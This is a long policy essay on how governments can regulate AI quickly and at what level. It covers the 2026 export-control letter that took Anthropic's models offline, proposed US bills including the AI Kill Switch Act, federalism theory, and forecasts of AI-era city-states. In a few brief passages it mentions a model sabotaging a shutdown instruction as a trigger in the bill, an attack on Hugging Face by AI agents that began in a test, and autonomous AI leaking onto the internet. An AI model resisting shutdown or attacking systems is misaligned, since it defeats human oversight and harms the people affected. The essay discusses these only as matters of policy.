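On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions four days later, and that the public could use Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July.

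The government had taken two leading models off the market in about a day and released them within three weeks, faster than any legislature could have done either. But the legal basis was thin. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a 2018 export control law and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions since 2009, it had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export, and a bill to change that was still before Congress. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Such a challenge is difficult because the 2018 law exempts most export control decisions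 from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which people usually challenge agencies in court.

The process was also opaque. The government did not publish the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody had expected the order, so developers could not have planned for it.

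Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show the government their models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" against those that did not. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request. By the end of June, some executives whose industry had backed Trump's deregulation were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

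Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call the episode an example of "presidential regulation", a term from a 2025 article by the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman. It means that a president uses his own powers to regulate the economy in ways Congress did not clearly foresee. Meyer and Sitaraman's examples include President Biden's reporting rules for AI developers. Presidents like this method because they don't have to invite public comment and courts review them less strictly than agencies, especially on foreign affairs and national security.

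Meyer and Sitaraman consider such regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or agency rules. In a passage quoted in a Jotwell review, they write that a president "decides which outside interest groups to consult". The June letter fits their definition only loosely, because a cabinet secretary issued it under an agency's statute, but it had all three faults. Outsiders could not read it, the official who defended it would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, and it lasted 18 days.

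### The case for executive power

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, defend executive power in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that legislatures and courts always respond late in a crisis because only the executive has the information and can act on it at once. After the September 11 attacks and in the financial crisis of 2008, Congress mostly gave the executive broad powers and the courts mostly deferred. Posner and Vermeule conclude that the separation of powers no longer restrains presidents much, but that elections, public opinion and the need for cooperation still do. Presidents who want people to trust them can also constrain themselves, for instance by appointing members of the other party or publishing their reasons.

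Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, made a milder case in a 2001 article. She argued that presidential direction of agencies makes the bureaucracy more open and responsive, because voters know who the president is but have usually never heard of the officials below him. Her argument covers presidents who steer agencies through their normal procedures, and it is much weaker when a president uses a private letter instead.

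The June episode supports Posner and Vermeule up to a point. The administration, rather than Congress or a court, ended the restrictions after weeks of negotiation with the company. But only executives and officials had a say in those negotiations. The order cut off the European Union's access to Mythos just after the EU had obtained it, and Europeans can't vote in American elections. The letter was secret, which limited what American voters could react to. Political restraint also works better on a president who can run again, and Trump can't.

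### What American courts allow

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect how far Congress can rely on agencies. From 1984 until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright*, decided in June 2024, the court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that regulates AI under a law written for telephones or exports is now more likely to lose in court.

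However, the court in *Loper Bright* accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to require "appropriate" measures. A statute telling the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" and revise the definition every year would therefore probably work. A separate line of cases requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance, so the statute would also need to state plainly that the agency may halt a model. These decisions make new legislation more necessary, but it can still be flexible.

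The other decision concerns who controls the agency. In 1935 the court allowed Congress to protect members of some commissions from dismissal without cause. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025, and her challenge brought the question back to the court. According to Kornbluh, presidents may now fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Kornbluh still favours an expert agency for AI, as do Ramzanali and Lenhart, who compare the government's reliance on old laws to the shortcuts programmers take in a hurry and have to fix later.

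A new AI commission would have expertise, but the president could dismiss members who displeased him. On Kagan's argument, this power has an advantage because voters would know whom to blame. It also makes detailed duties in the statute more valuable. A president could dismiss a commissioner for enforcing a testing requirement, but that would not stop a default rule from taking effect automatically or prevent citizens from suing where the statute allows it.

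### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several plans that combine speed and control in different ways. Only one of the three in the table is a bill with published text.

| | SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Kelly framework | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Outline, 19 November | Framework | Bill in committee since July |
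| Who sets the details | Assigned testers check models against federal safety requirements | Standards institute, national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies | Department of Homeland Security |
| Deadline | None announced | Six months for standards | 90 days for rules; 15 days for incident reports |
| Emergency power | "Targeted" authority to stop a dangerous model | None reported | Orders to slow, restrict or shut down a model |
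| Main sanctions | Civil penalties; liability for foreseeable injuries | Liability for knowingly hiding serious risks | Fines of up to $20 million a day |

Senator Mark Kelly's plan is the most thorough attempt to delegate. Agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as health authorities do for laboratories that handle pathogens. The six-month deadline is short for American agencies, judging by the sixteen rules that the auditors traced, and several agencies would have to agree. Unless the bill includes a default rule, missing the deadline would lead to a lawsuit at most.

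The SAFE AI Act would act before harm occurs by having government-assigned testers examine a model before its release, or before a company used it widely inside its own business. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, also promises "strong government oversight and due process", but the sponsors have not yet published a text, so it is unclear how a company would appeal or how long an emergency order would last.

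The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their largest models. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence services. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the possible grounds for an order include a model's sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or a model's unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The measures would have to be proportionate, so an official might begin by disabling one capability.

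The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others; the attack began in a test, with an unreleased model. The bill's 15-day limit for reports would also have been slow for an attack that lasted three days. The bill also writes a $100 million training-cost threshold into the statute, similar to the one in SB 1047 that DeepSeek made look outdated.

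Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, doubts that officials could use the power in time to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says misuse is more likely and warns that companies might do only what the government requires. The worry about misuse is reasonable after the June letter. But a president can apparently already take a model offline under export law, with no list of triggers and no duty to act proportionately. A statute that sets out the grounds for doing so could therefore narrow executive power, provided it also stopped presidents from using export law instead.

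Anthropic's draft bill does close that route, but it makes the power very hard to use. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would also need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Going to a judge need not take long, since federal courts can issue temporary orders within a day. The threshold is the greater obstacle, because officials rarely have strong evidence of a disaster that has not happened. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft after critics attacked it. A Senate draft reported in September would let the government block unsafe models and would place a duty of care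 on developers (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Laws written with AI

AI could also speed up lawmaking. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to draft laws, link them to court rulings and government services, and suggest amendments as their effects became visible. The government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. But the country has little of the procedure that slows lawmaking elsewhere. Its only national assembly advises on laws and cannot block them.

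AI would save less time in a democracy, because drafting is only part of the work. If drafting takes six months of a three-year process and AI cuts it by 70%, the total falls by about four months, or 12%. Most of the remaining time goes to persuading people to agree.

AI may help more with public consultation. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported that it sorted them into almost the same themes as officials did. The government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year. But AI also makes it easy to submit comments from invented people. Even before today's chatbots, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the American "net neutrality" rules of 2017 were fake, according to New York's attorney general. An agency that uses AI to summarise public comments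 would need to know which ones came from real people.

When AI drafts a law, elected politicians still answer for it if they vote on it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a short ordinance on stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues had not known, but they had read and approved the text, and voters could hold them responsible as usual. This is less reassuring for longer texts, because few members of a parliament could check a thousand pages of amendments every month.

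In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expect companies' AI agents to act faster than human regulators can respond. In their hypothetical example, an agent obtains permits for an infrastructure project before the people the project would displace can object. They suggest AI agents that act as democratic representatives and negotiate limits on such a project in real time. These agents would work from a structured record of citizens' values and give reasons that outsiders could audit. A system that only extrapolated from people's past preferences, they say, would lack accountability and miss changes of mind.

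One might build that record with an existing method such as Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in deciding. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm uses these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

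That result is encouraging for a method of consultation, but the participants were judging advice from a chatbot. They might be less forgiving of an agent that had just agreed to a motorway through their neighbourhood. An audit can show that the agent gave a bad reason, but the agent has no seat to lose, and the public may not know who chose its training data and wrote its instructions. Someone who can lose office would therefore have to answer for what it agrees to. A minister could approve each agreement, but that would bring back much of the delay. Alternatively, the legislature could set limits in advance, let the agent bargain within them, and keep the right to cancel the result for some weeks. This second arrangement is ordinary delegation to a very fast delegate, and it only suits decisions that can still be reversed a few weeks later.

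## Why smaller jurisdictions might regulate better or worse

Delegation, deadlines and triggers can help a national government act faster, but it usually still writes one rule for the whole country. Economists have debated since the 1950s when many smaller governments would do better. They were mostly thinking about schools, taxes and pollution, so their conclusions apply to AI only where their assumptions hold.

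### Choosing a government by moving

If a town asks its residents how much they would pay for a public good such as a park, each has a reason to understate the amount and enjoy the park at other people's expense. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the American economist Charles Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. A family that cares about schools moves to a town with high taxes and good schools, much as a shopper picks among goods with fixed prices. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each family comes to getting what it wants.

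Tiebout's model depends on strong assumptions. It supposes that people can move freely, know how the towns differ, and have many towns to choose from. It also supposes that nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends, and that no town's services help or harm its neighbours. Finally, it assumes that each town has a best size, set by some resource it cannot expand, and tries to reach that size. In Tiebout's example, a 500-yard beach suits a town of 13,000, and anyone else who wants to live there has to accept the next best town.

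For some uses of AI, these assumptions hold fairly well. A town can decide whether its police use facial recognition or its schools give pupils chatbots, and a family that objects strongly can move a few miles away. But few families would move for that reason alone. They would also need to know what they were choosing, and hardly anyone can tell how often a police department's software misidentifies people. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a small group of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on towns to benefit everyone. Those movers would still need the police to publish their error rates in order to compare towns.

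Tiebout's model assumes that one jurisdiction's policies do not affect its neighbours, but this assumption fails for the most capable AI models. A family cannot escape an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered virus by moving to a more careful jurisdiction. Tiebout knew that such effects, which economists call spillovers, limited his model. He noted that a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and loses when its neighbour has poor law enforcement. Where spillovers were important enough, he thought some functions might have to move to a larger unit, and he cited the FBI as an example. His paper therefore supports local decisions about chatbots in schools much better than local decisions about how companies train frontier models.

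People who favour competition between jurisdictions often have companies in mind rather than families. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, describes Tiebout's paper as the main intellectual foundation of the case for tax competition. But an AI developer's move shows what suits the developer, which may be quite different from what residents want, and it takes tax revenue away from the people who stay. According to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's*, the economist James Buchanan disagreed with Tiebout for a related reason, because he saw mobility as a cause of inefficiency.

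Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why moving away can make a bad government worse. Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it, for example by complaining or voting. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The most demanding customers switched to lorries, and the railways could rely on public money, so nobody with much influence pressed them to improve.

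Residents can try to influence AI regulation but can rarely leave the jurisdiction, while a developer can lobby and also threaten to leave, which gives its lobbying more weight. In May 2023, during the negotiations over the AI Act, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. He took this back within days, and the EU passed its law. The same remark would have been far more alarming to a city that depended on one AI company for much of its tax revenue.

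### Fitting rules to local preferences

Another argument for small units doesn't depend on people moving. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates argued that local governments that each provide what their own residents want do at least as well as a central government that provides the same thing everywhere, as long as there are no spillovers and the central government has no cost advantage. He called this the decentralisation theorem. *Optimal fiscal federalism* presents this as a choice between the inefficiency of central governments imposing too much uniformity and that of local governments neglecting the effects on their neighbours.

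Suppose one region wants AI rules with a strictness of 2 and another wants 8, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference between the strictness it wants and the strictness it gets. A single rule at 5 gives each region a loss of 9, or 18 in total. If each region chooses its own rule, that loss disappears. Local choice is therefore better unless the harm the regions' decisions do to each other, plus any duplicated costs, exceeds 18.

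Preferences differ over whether a chatbot may act as a therapist or mark a child's homework, but much less over whether a stranger should be able to get a model's help with a pathogen. A local rule on pathogens would therefore gain little and have large spillovers. The cost condition also fails for frontier models. The American testing centre already struggles to compete with companies for experts, and fifty state centres would bid for the same few people.

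Oates's comparison is also a little unfair to central governments, which can and often do write different rules for different regions. His later survey of the field, *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates 1999), also discusses "laboratory federalism", the idea that local governments can try out policies for one another.

### States as laboratories

The idea of states as laboratories comes from Brandeis's (1932) dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. In 1925 Oklahoma had made it a crime to sell ice without a licence, which officials could refuse if existing companies already met the demand. The Supreme Court blocked the law, but Brandeis thought a "single courageous state" should be free to try such experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". He did not claim that the law would work, and wrote that "nobody knows" whether the economic theory behind it was sound.

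That condition held for ice, because even if the licences made ice expensive in Oklahoma City, nobody in Maine paid more. It also mostly holds when a state tries a strict rule on medical AI and its hospitals end up with fewer useful tools. It fails when a state relaxes a safety rule and someone steals the weights of a model developed there. A National Review article mentions the similar worry that lax gun laws in one state affect neighbouring states. Trying a stricter AI rule is therefore usually safer for outsiders than trying a laxer one, although a developer may respond to the strict rule by moving somewhere with no rule.

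States' policy experiments also have to produce results that people can interpret. Wiseman and Owen point out in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that these experiments vary greatly in rigour, for example in whether they control for other possible causes of the result. Rules meant to prevent rare disasters are especially hard to evaluate. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of a serious AI accident in a state from 2% to 1%, and 25 of the 50 states adopt it. Over five years, the expected number of accidents is 2.5 in the states without the rule and 1.25 in the states with it, a difference that could easily be luck. The states would also mostly be using the same few models, so their results would not be independent. Comparing states works much better for rules on biased hiring software, which affects thousands of applicants a month.

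The results may also arrive too late. If a state took a year to pass a law and two more to see its effects, the length of tasks AI can do would have doubled nine times by then, assuming it doubles every four months. Lessons about liability or enforcement might still be useful, but those about a particular test probably would not.

### Why too few places experiment

Suppose an experiment with a new AI rule costs 8 and gives each of 50 jurisdictions information worth 5. A jurisdiction that pays for the experiment alone loses 3, so none runs it, although the 50 together would gain 250 − 8 = 242 if one did. A national grant of slightly more than 3 would make the experiment worthwhile for a single jurisdiction.

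An experiment can go undone even when a jurisdiction would benefit from running it alone. If the cost is 4, a jurisdiction gains 1 by running the experiment itself and 5 if another one does. Suppose all 50 decide at the same time and none is the obvious candidate. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each runs the experiment with a probability of less than half a percent, and there is about an 80% chance that nobody does. In practice, states can see what others are doing and take turns, so this is close to the worst case.

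Besides the incentive to free-ride, politicians have another reason to wait, which *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) identifies as the risk that an experiment will hurt their chances of re-election. Suppose a governor has a 70% chance of re-election if she does nothing. An experiment that succeeds half the time would raise her chance to 85% if it worked and cut it to 35% if it failed, for an average of 60%. She declines, even if the experiment would on average be good for her state. A neighbouring governor can copy a success later without having taken the risk. *Political Accountability and Policy Experimentation* (Willems, 2013) also finds that the desire for re-election favours the status quo when voters are unsure how competent their politicians are, and suggests that direct democracy could sometimes help.

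Presidents also want to be re-elected, so the argument from re-election favours large governments less clearly than the argument from free-riding does. But a president gets credit from the whole country when a national experiment works.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013; journal version 2015) examines which experiments governments run as well as how many. Earlier economic work had mostly focused on the number. In the model, two jurisdictions first choose how strict a rule to try. Each then decides whether to pay for an experiment that might make its rule work better. After seeing both results, each keeps its own rule or copies its neighbour's. Together, they do best only if each moves its rule part of the way towards what the other wants, so that a success is useful to both.

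Two jurisdictions left to themselves never try rules that are closer together than their ideal rules, and if they are fairly similar, they try rules that are further apart. Each picks a rule that its neighbour would dislike copying, so that the neighbour has to run its own experiment. Suppose the two places' ideal rules are at 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale. Running an experiment lowers a place's payoff by 0.3 and succeeds half the time, a success is worth 1, and a rule d points from a place's ideal lowers its payoff by d²/24. The best rules to try would be at 4.5 and 5.5, but in the model's equilibrium the two places try 3.8 and 6.2.

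American states often copy each other's bills almost word for word, and it is hard to think of a legislature that has knowingly passed a worse law to prevent this. Callander made a milder and more plausible claim to Andrews (2015), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school. He said that a state with no stake in its neighbours chooses "a policy that fits me perfectly" over one that would also be acceptable to them.

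Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let the experiments run and then impose a single rule on everyone. Because each jurisdiction wants its own rule to win this "policy tournament", it has more reason to experiment and to choose a rule the others can accept. Callander's example, as Andrews reports it, is the health reform that Massachusetts enacted under Governor Mitt Romney, which became a model for President Obama's national law. For AI, this argument supports national rules that replace state laws after the states have learned something, but it doesn't support blocking those laws in advance.

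Even then, a tournament between two places can help only if each experiment has less than a 50% chance of success. A place then tries hard because it might otherwise have to adopt its neighbour's failed rule. If success is likely, the tournament discourages effort, since a place may have to give up a rule that works. With n places and a success probability of p, leaving the places alone is always better in the model when n is at least 1/p. For the 50 American states, a later national rule could improve matters only if each experiment had less than a 2% chance of success. Forced uniformity never produces the best possible outcome in the model, but payments do if a place that copies a rule pays the right price to the place that developed it.

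Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) seems to disagree with Callander and Harstad, finding that a larger number of local governments favours centralisation. This is because the central government in his model can run an experiment itself and use the result everywhere, so each lesson is worth more when there are more places to apply it. In Callander and Harstad's model, the central government can only step in at the end. Strumpf also finds that local governments may experiment more when there are several policies to try, since each learns more from trying something new than from repeating a neighbour's experiment. AI policy fits that description, since licences, audits, incident reports and liability rules are all largely untested.

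### When most of the harm falls elsewhere

Suppose a safety rule prevents 100 units of harm worldwide, but the place that adopts it loses 20 units, perhaps because a developer invests less there. A place comes out ahead only if it would otherwise bear more than 20% of the harm. One that would bear 25% gains 25 units and adopts the rule, while one that would bear 1% gains 1 unit and declines it.

By this measure, most national governments are also too small. If the harm fell evenly on the world's population, Singapore would bear less than 0.1% of it. The United States would bear about 4% and would decline the rule, and even India and China would fall a little short of 20%. If the harm were proportional to economic output, as it might be in a large cyberattack, the United States would bear about a quarter and would act alone.

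Small jurisdictions can share the cost of preventing a harm. Suppose prevention costs 20 and avoids a harm of 100, of which five jurisdictions each bear 5%. Each can pay 4 and gain 1. But if one drops out and the others carry on, it still gets its benefit of 5 for nothing, while the other four pay 5 each and only break even. Voters face the same temptation to free-ride in other fields. The American Prospect (2001) pointed out that Americans who want fewer career politicians in Congress may still prefer that other states adopt term limits while their own keeps its senior members.

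These calculations assume that a government cares only about its own residents, which is too cynical. The sponsor of New York's AI safety bill said it would protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world", according to The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*. A harder problem is that the places most willing to adopt a rule often have no developers to lose, and may be unable to enforce it.

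### How lax rules spread, and how strict ones do

In a race to the bottom, places that compete for a company weaken their rules until all of them have less protection than they want. Suppose two cities compete for a data centre investment worth 10. The city with the laxer rule gets all of it, and they split it evenly if their rules are equal. A strict rule is worth 4 to each city. If both are strict, each gets 5 + 4 = 9. If only one relaxes its rule, it gets 10 and the other gets 4. Each city does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, so both relax and each gets 5. If the strict rule were worth more than 5 to each city, neither would relax it.

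Credit cards show how far such a race can go when a company can follow its home state's law in other states. In 1978 the Supreme Court decided that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest its home state allowed. South Dakota abolished its interest cap in 1980, Citibank moved its card business there, and Delaware soon passed a similar law. Caps in other states then did little to protect people who held those cards. A federal law that let AI developers follow only their home state's rules would give states the same incentive to attract companies by loosening their rules.

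Competition does not always have this result. In 1988 Oates and Robert Schwab modelled towns that compete for investment and whose residents want both higher wages and clean air. If the pollution stays in the town and the town does not tax capital, residents choose the right standard, because they breathe whatever they allow. The same could be true of a city's rules on software used in hiring, but it is much less likely for rules on frontier models, because most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

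Strict rules can spread too. Since 1967 federal law has let California set its own car emissions standards, and carmakers have often met them in cars they sell elsewhere because they want to sell in California and prefer to build one version. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, and the law professor Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect" for EU rules. Her conditions for it include a large market, the capacity to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move, and products that are expensive to make in several versions.

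A small city fails the first of these. A developer that earned $10 million a year there would leave rather than spend $50 million a year to comply with the city's rule, but it would spend that much to stay in a market worth $5 billion.

Whether developers can make different versions for different jurisdictions depends on what the rule covers. The Regulatory Review's article argues that they cannot train a separate model for each state, because training takes months and they cannot split the work by jurisdiction. A large market's rule on training would therefore tend to apply everywhere. Withholding a finished product from one jurisdiction is much easier. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, and Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its new image-processing Llama models in the EU. Strict rules on products may keep a product out of a jurisdiction without changing it elsewhere.

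When a rule spreads, people in other places live under a law they had no vote on. The Regulatory Review's article argues that this is undemocratic and that the US Constitution forbids states to regulate beyond their borders, though it acknowledges that the legal basis is unsettled. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, and declined to adopt a general ban on state laws with such effects outside the state. The democratic objection is more serious than the legal one, but it also applies to inaction, since people in Ohio have no vote on whether California lets its companies train a dangerous model without any rule.

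### Four questions for a proposal

Anyone who wants to move authority over AI to a smaller jurisdiction can ask who bears the harm, whether the jurisdiction can enforce its rule and reverse a failure, and whether others can learn from the result. The answers vary greatly depending on what is being regulated.

| | Chatbots in schools | Hiring software | Safety tests for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
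| Who bears the harm? | Local pupils | Mostly local applicants | Potentially people everywhere |
| Can a small jurisdiction enforce the rule? | Yes, if it runs the schools | Usually, against local employers | Only if it hosts the developer or has a market the developer wants |
| Can it reverse a failure? | Mostly, by withdrawing the product | Often, with compensation | Not if a model's weights leak or a virus spreads |
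| Can others learn from the result? | Yes, within a year or two | Yes, if employers publish their data | About costs and procedures, but hardly about disasters prevented |

Reversibility should count for more than learning when the two conflict, because people who cannot recover from an experiment gain little from its lessons. Who bears the risk, and whether the harm can be reversed, also depend on whether the smaller jurisdiction wants to add a rule or remove one. A state that adds a safety test mainly risks its own investment, and can repeal the test if developers leave. A charter city that attracts developers by waiving a national test puts outsiders at risk, and repealing the waiver would not bring back a model that had already escaped.

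## Proposals for city-states, charter cities and network states

Samuel Hammond, Mustafa Suleyman and Stephen Sims warn that AI could weaken or break up nation-states, though people cite them in favour of AI-era city-states. Paul Romer and Balaji Srinivasan do want new cities and countries, but for other reasons, and AI hardly appears in their plans. The predictions and the proposals need different evidence, because a forecast of fragmentation can be correct even if fragmentation would be a disaster, and a charter city can be a good idea without any existing state breaking up.

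### Hammond's default path

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) is a series of essays by Hammond, now chief economist at that think tank. He describes what he expects if American government stays as slow as it is. He calls this the default path but would much prefer governments to adapt fast enough to avoid it.

Hammond starts from an idea that the economist Ronald Coase used in 1937 to explain why companies exist. Hiring an employee saves a company the trouble of finding a contractor, agreeing a price and checking the work for every task. Hammond thinks governments exist partly for the same reason. Neighbours could in principle pay one another to stop polluting, but so many people would have to agree that a tax is easier. AI could change this, because software agents might search, bargain and check on people for almost nothing.

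Suppose 100 households would each gain $200 from a shared camera network, but every pair of them has to reach an agreement. At $10 each, the 4,950 agreements would cost $49,500, far more than the $20,000 the households stand to gain, so they leave security to the town. If AI agents can settle each agreement for $1, the bargaining costs $4,950 and the households may prefer to provide their own security. Hammond imagines neighbours buying drones and connecting their doorbell cameras to facial recognition by the late 2030s. Burglars would avoid those streets and presumably go to streets where residents couldn't afford the system.

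Cheaper monitoring should help governments too. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. He still expects liberal governments to lose ground to companies, which adopt AI faster and are less restricted by constitutional rights. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, a defendant could still refuse the test under the Fifth Amendment, but an employer could secretly run it on a video of a job interview. The argument about rights is weakened by the fact that private surveillance can also strengthen the state, as when American agencies buy location data from commercial brokers.

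The third part of *AI and Leviathan* presents a timeline in which, between 2032 and 2035, people use AI to file so many lawsuits that courts have to ration their time, and regulators lose track of the companies they supervise. Businesses take their disputes to private AI arbitrators, and shoppers trust private safety ratings more than government inspectors. By 2039 the federal government has handed much of its administrative work to contractors. From 2040, many cities give up their charters and reincorporate as company towns resembling Singapore. Investors pay for public services and recover the money through land rents. The main service is security, including checkpoints that scan arriving cars and sensors that test waste water for engineered pathogens.

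Hammond's main precedent for this sequence is Uber. Within a few years, most riders in New York moved from taxis to apps, whose ratings partly replaced public licensing. But the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission still licenses Uber's drivers. After the apps overwhelmed the old rules, the city wrote new ones in 2018, capping the number of ride-hailing cars and adopting minimum pay for their drivers.

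The forecast ends in about 2045 in Solano County, California, where technology investors had in fact been buying land for a new city when Hammond wrote. In his story, the area has become a free city for AI engineers, who are about to switch on a superintelligent system, and no government is left that could stop them. Hammond argues that AI may destroy the institutions people need to control more powerful AI before that AI arrives, and the city-states in his forecast are part of that danger.

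### The forecast after three years

Some of Hammond's early dates have held up fairly well. He expected AI to produce the vast majority of online content by about 2027, and Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that roughly half of new web articles were machine-written. He also expected weakly autonomous AI systems to leak onto the internet and infect computers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to this, but it began in a test.

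He was less accurate about control. His timeline has larger models being easier to control, but the attack on Hugging Face by agents makes that harder to believe. He also predicted that the US government would not regulate frontier companies until sometime between 2028 and 2031. Congress has been as slow as he predicted, but the executive branch took two of Anthropic's models off the market in about a day in June 2026. The EU has been able to fine developers since August. The overloaded courts and company towns are still at least five years away in his timeline, so events so far can't confirm or refute those predictions.

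In 2026 Forethought interviewed Hammond about many of the same themes. He discussed Estonia's "government-as-API" as a model for an age of advanced AI. An API lets one program request data or a service from another, so a citizen's software could deal with the tax office without a form or a queue. He also discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in a society where goods are no longer scarce. Estonia is a small national democracy and the UAE is a federation of monarchies, so neither shows cities replacing a failed national government. In 2023 Hammond had put the two in different categories when he described three outcomes for countries after 2040: an open society like Estonia's, a Chinese-style police state or Gulf monarchy, and a failed state.

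Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, that we should expect a technological change as large as industrialisation to bring institutional change on a similar scale. This is plausible, but we cannot infer from it what the new institutions would look like, or whether they would be smaller.

### Weak states, police states and the corridor between them

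Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, gives a similar warning in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He expects AI and synthetic biology to give more power to large companies and authoritarian governments, because they have the most data and computing. Small groups would also gain power, because they could run schools, clinics and even armed forces without a state. His example is Hezbollah, which has run hospitals, schools and a militia inside Lebanon. More groups like it would mean more self-government in one sense, but most Lebanese had no say in when Hezbollah went to war. Suleyman wants to strengthen nation-states. He proposes that governments license developers, audit their systems, and use the small number of chip suppliers to gain time.

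Sims (2026), in *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, thinks strong states will tighten their control while weak ones lose it. Sims, a political scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, starts from two attacks in June 2025. Ukraine hid drones in cargo trucks and used them to hit bombers deep inside Russia, and twelve days later Israel used drones launched from inside Iran against Iranian air defences. Generals used to treat the interior of a large country as fairly safe. If a truck can now carry an attack almost anywhere, Sims argues, rebels and terrorists could leave fragile governments unable to protect people, and warlords or companies would take over. He compares such companies to the Hudson's Bay Company, which governed much of what is now Canada on Britain's behalf. Stronger states would respond by hardening their borders and using AI to watch their own citizens constantly.

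Sims offers this as a thought experiment, and he fears both the police state and the lawless regions around it. His examples come from Ukraine and Israel, which are states with large intelligence services, and Ukraine said its attack took about a year and a half to prepare. They show that a state can now strike deep inside a larger one, but they are weaker evidence that a few dozen rebels could do the same.

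Hammond and Sims both compare AI with the printing press. Printing helped break the Catholic Church's hold on much of Europe, but it also helped kings keep records, collect taxes and absorb smaller territories. Sims adds in his New Atlantis essay that the Church itself became more centralised in response. Someone in 1500 who knew that printing would upset the political order could not have predicted whether power would pass to larger or smaller units, and we are probably in the same position with AI.

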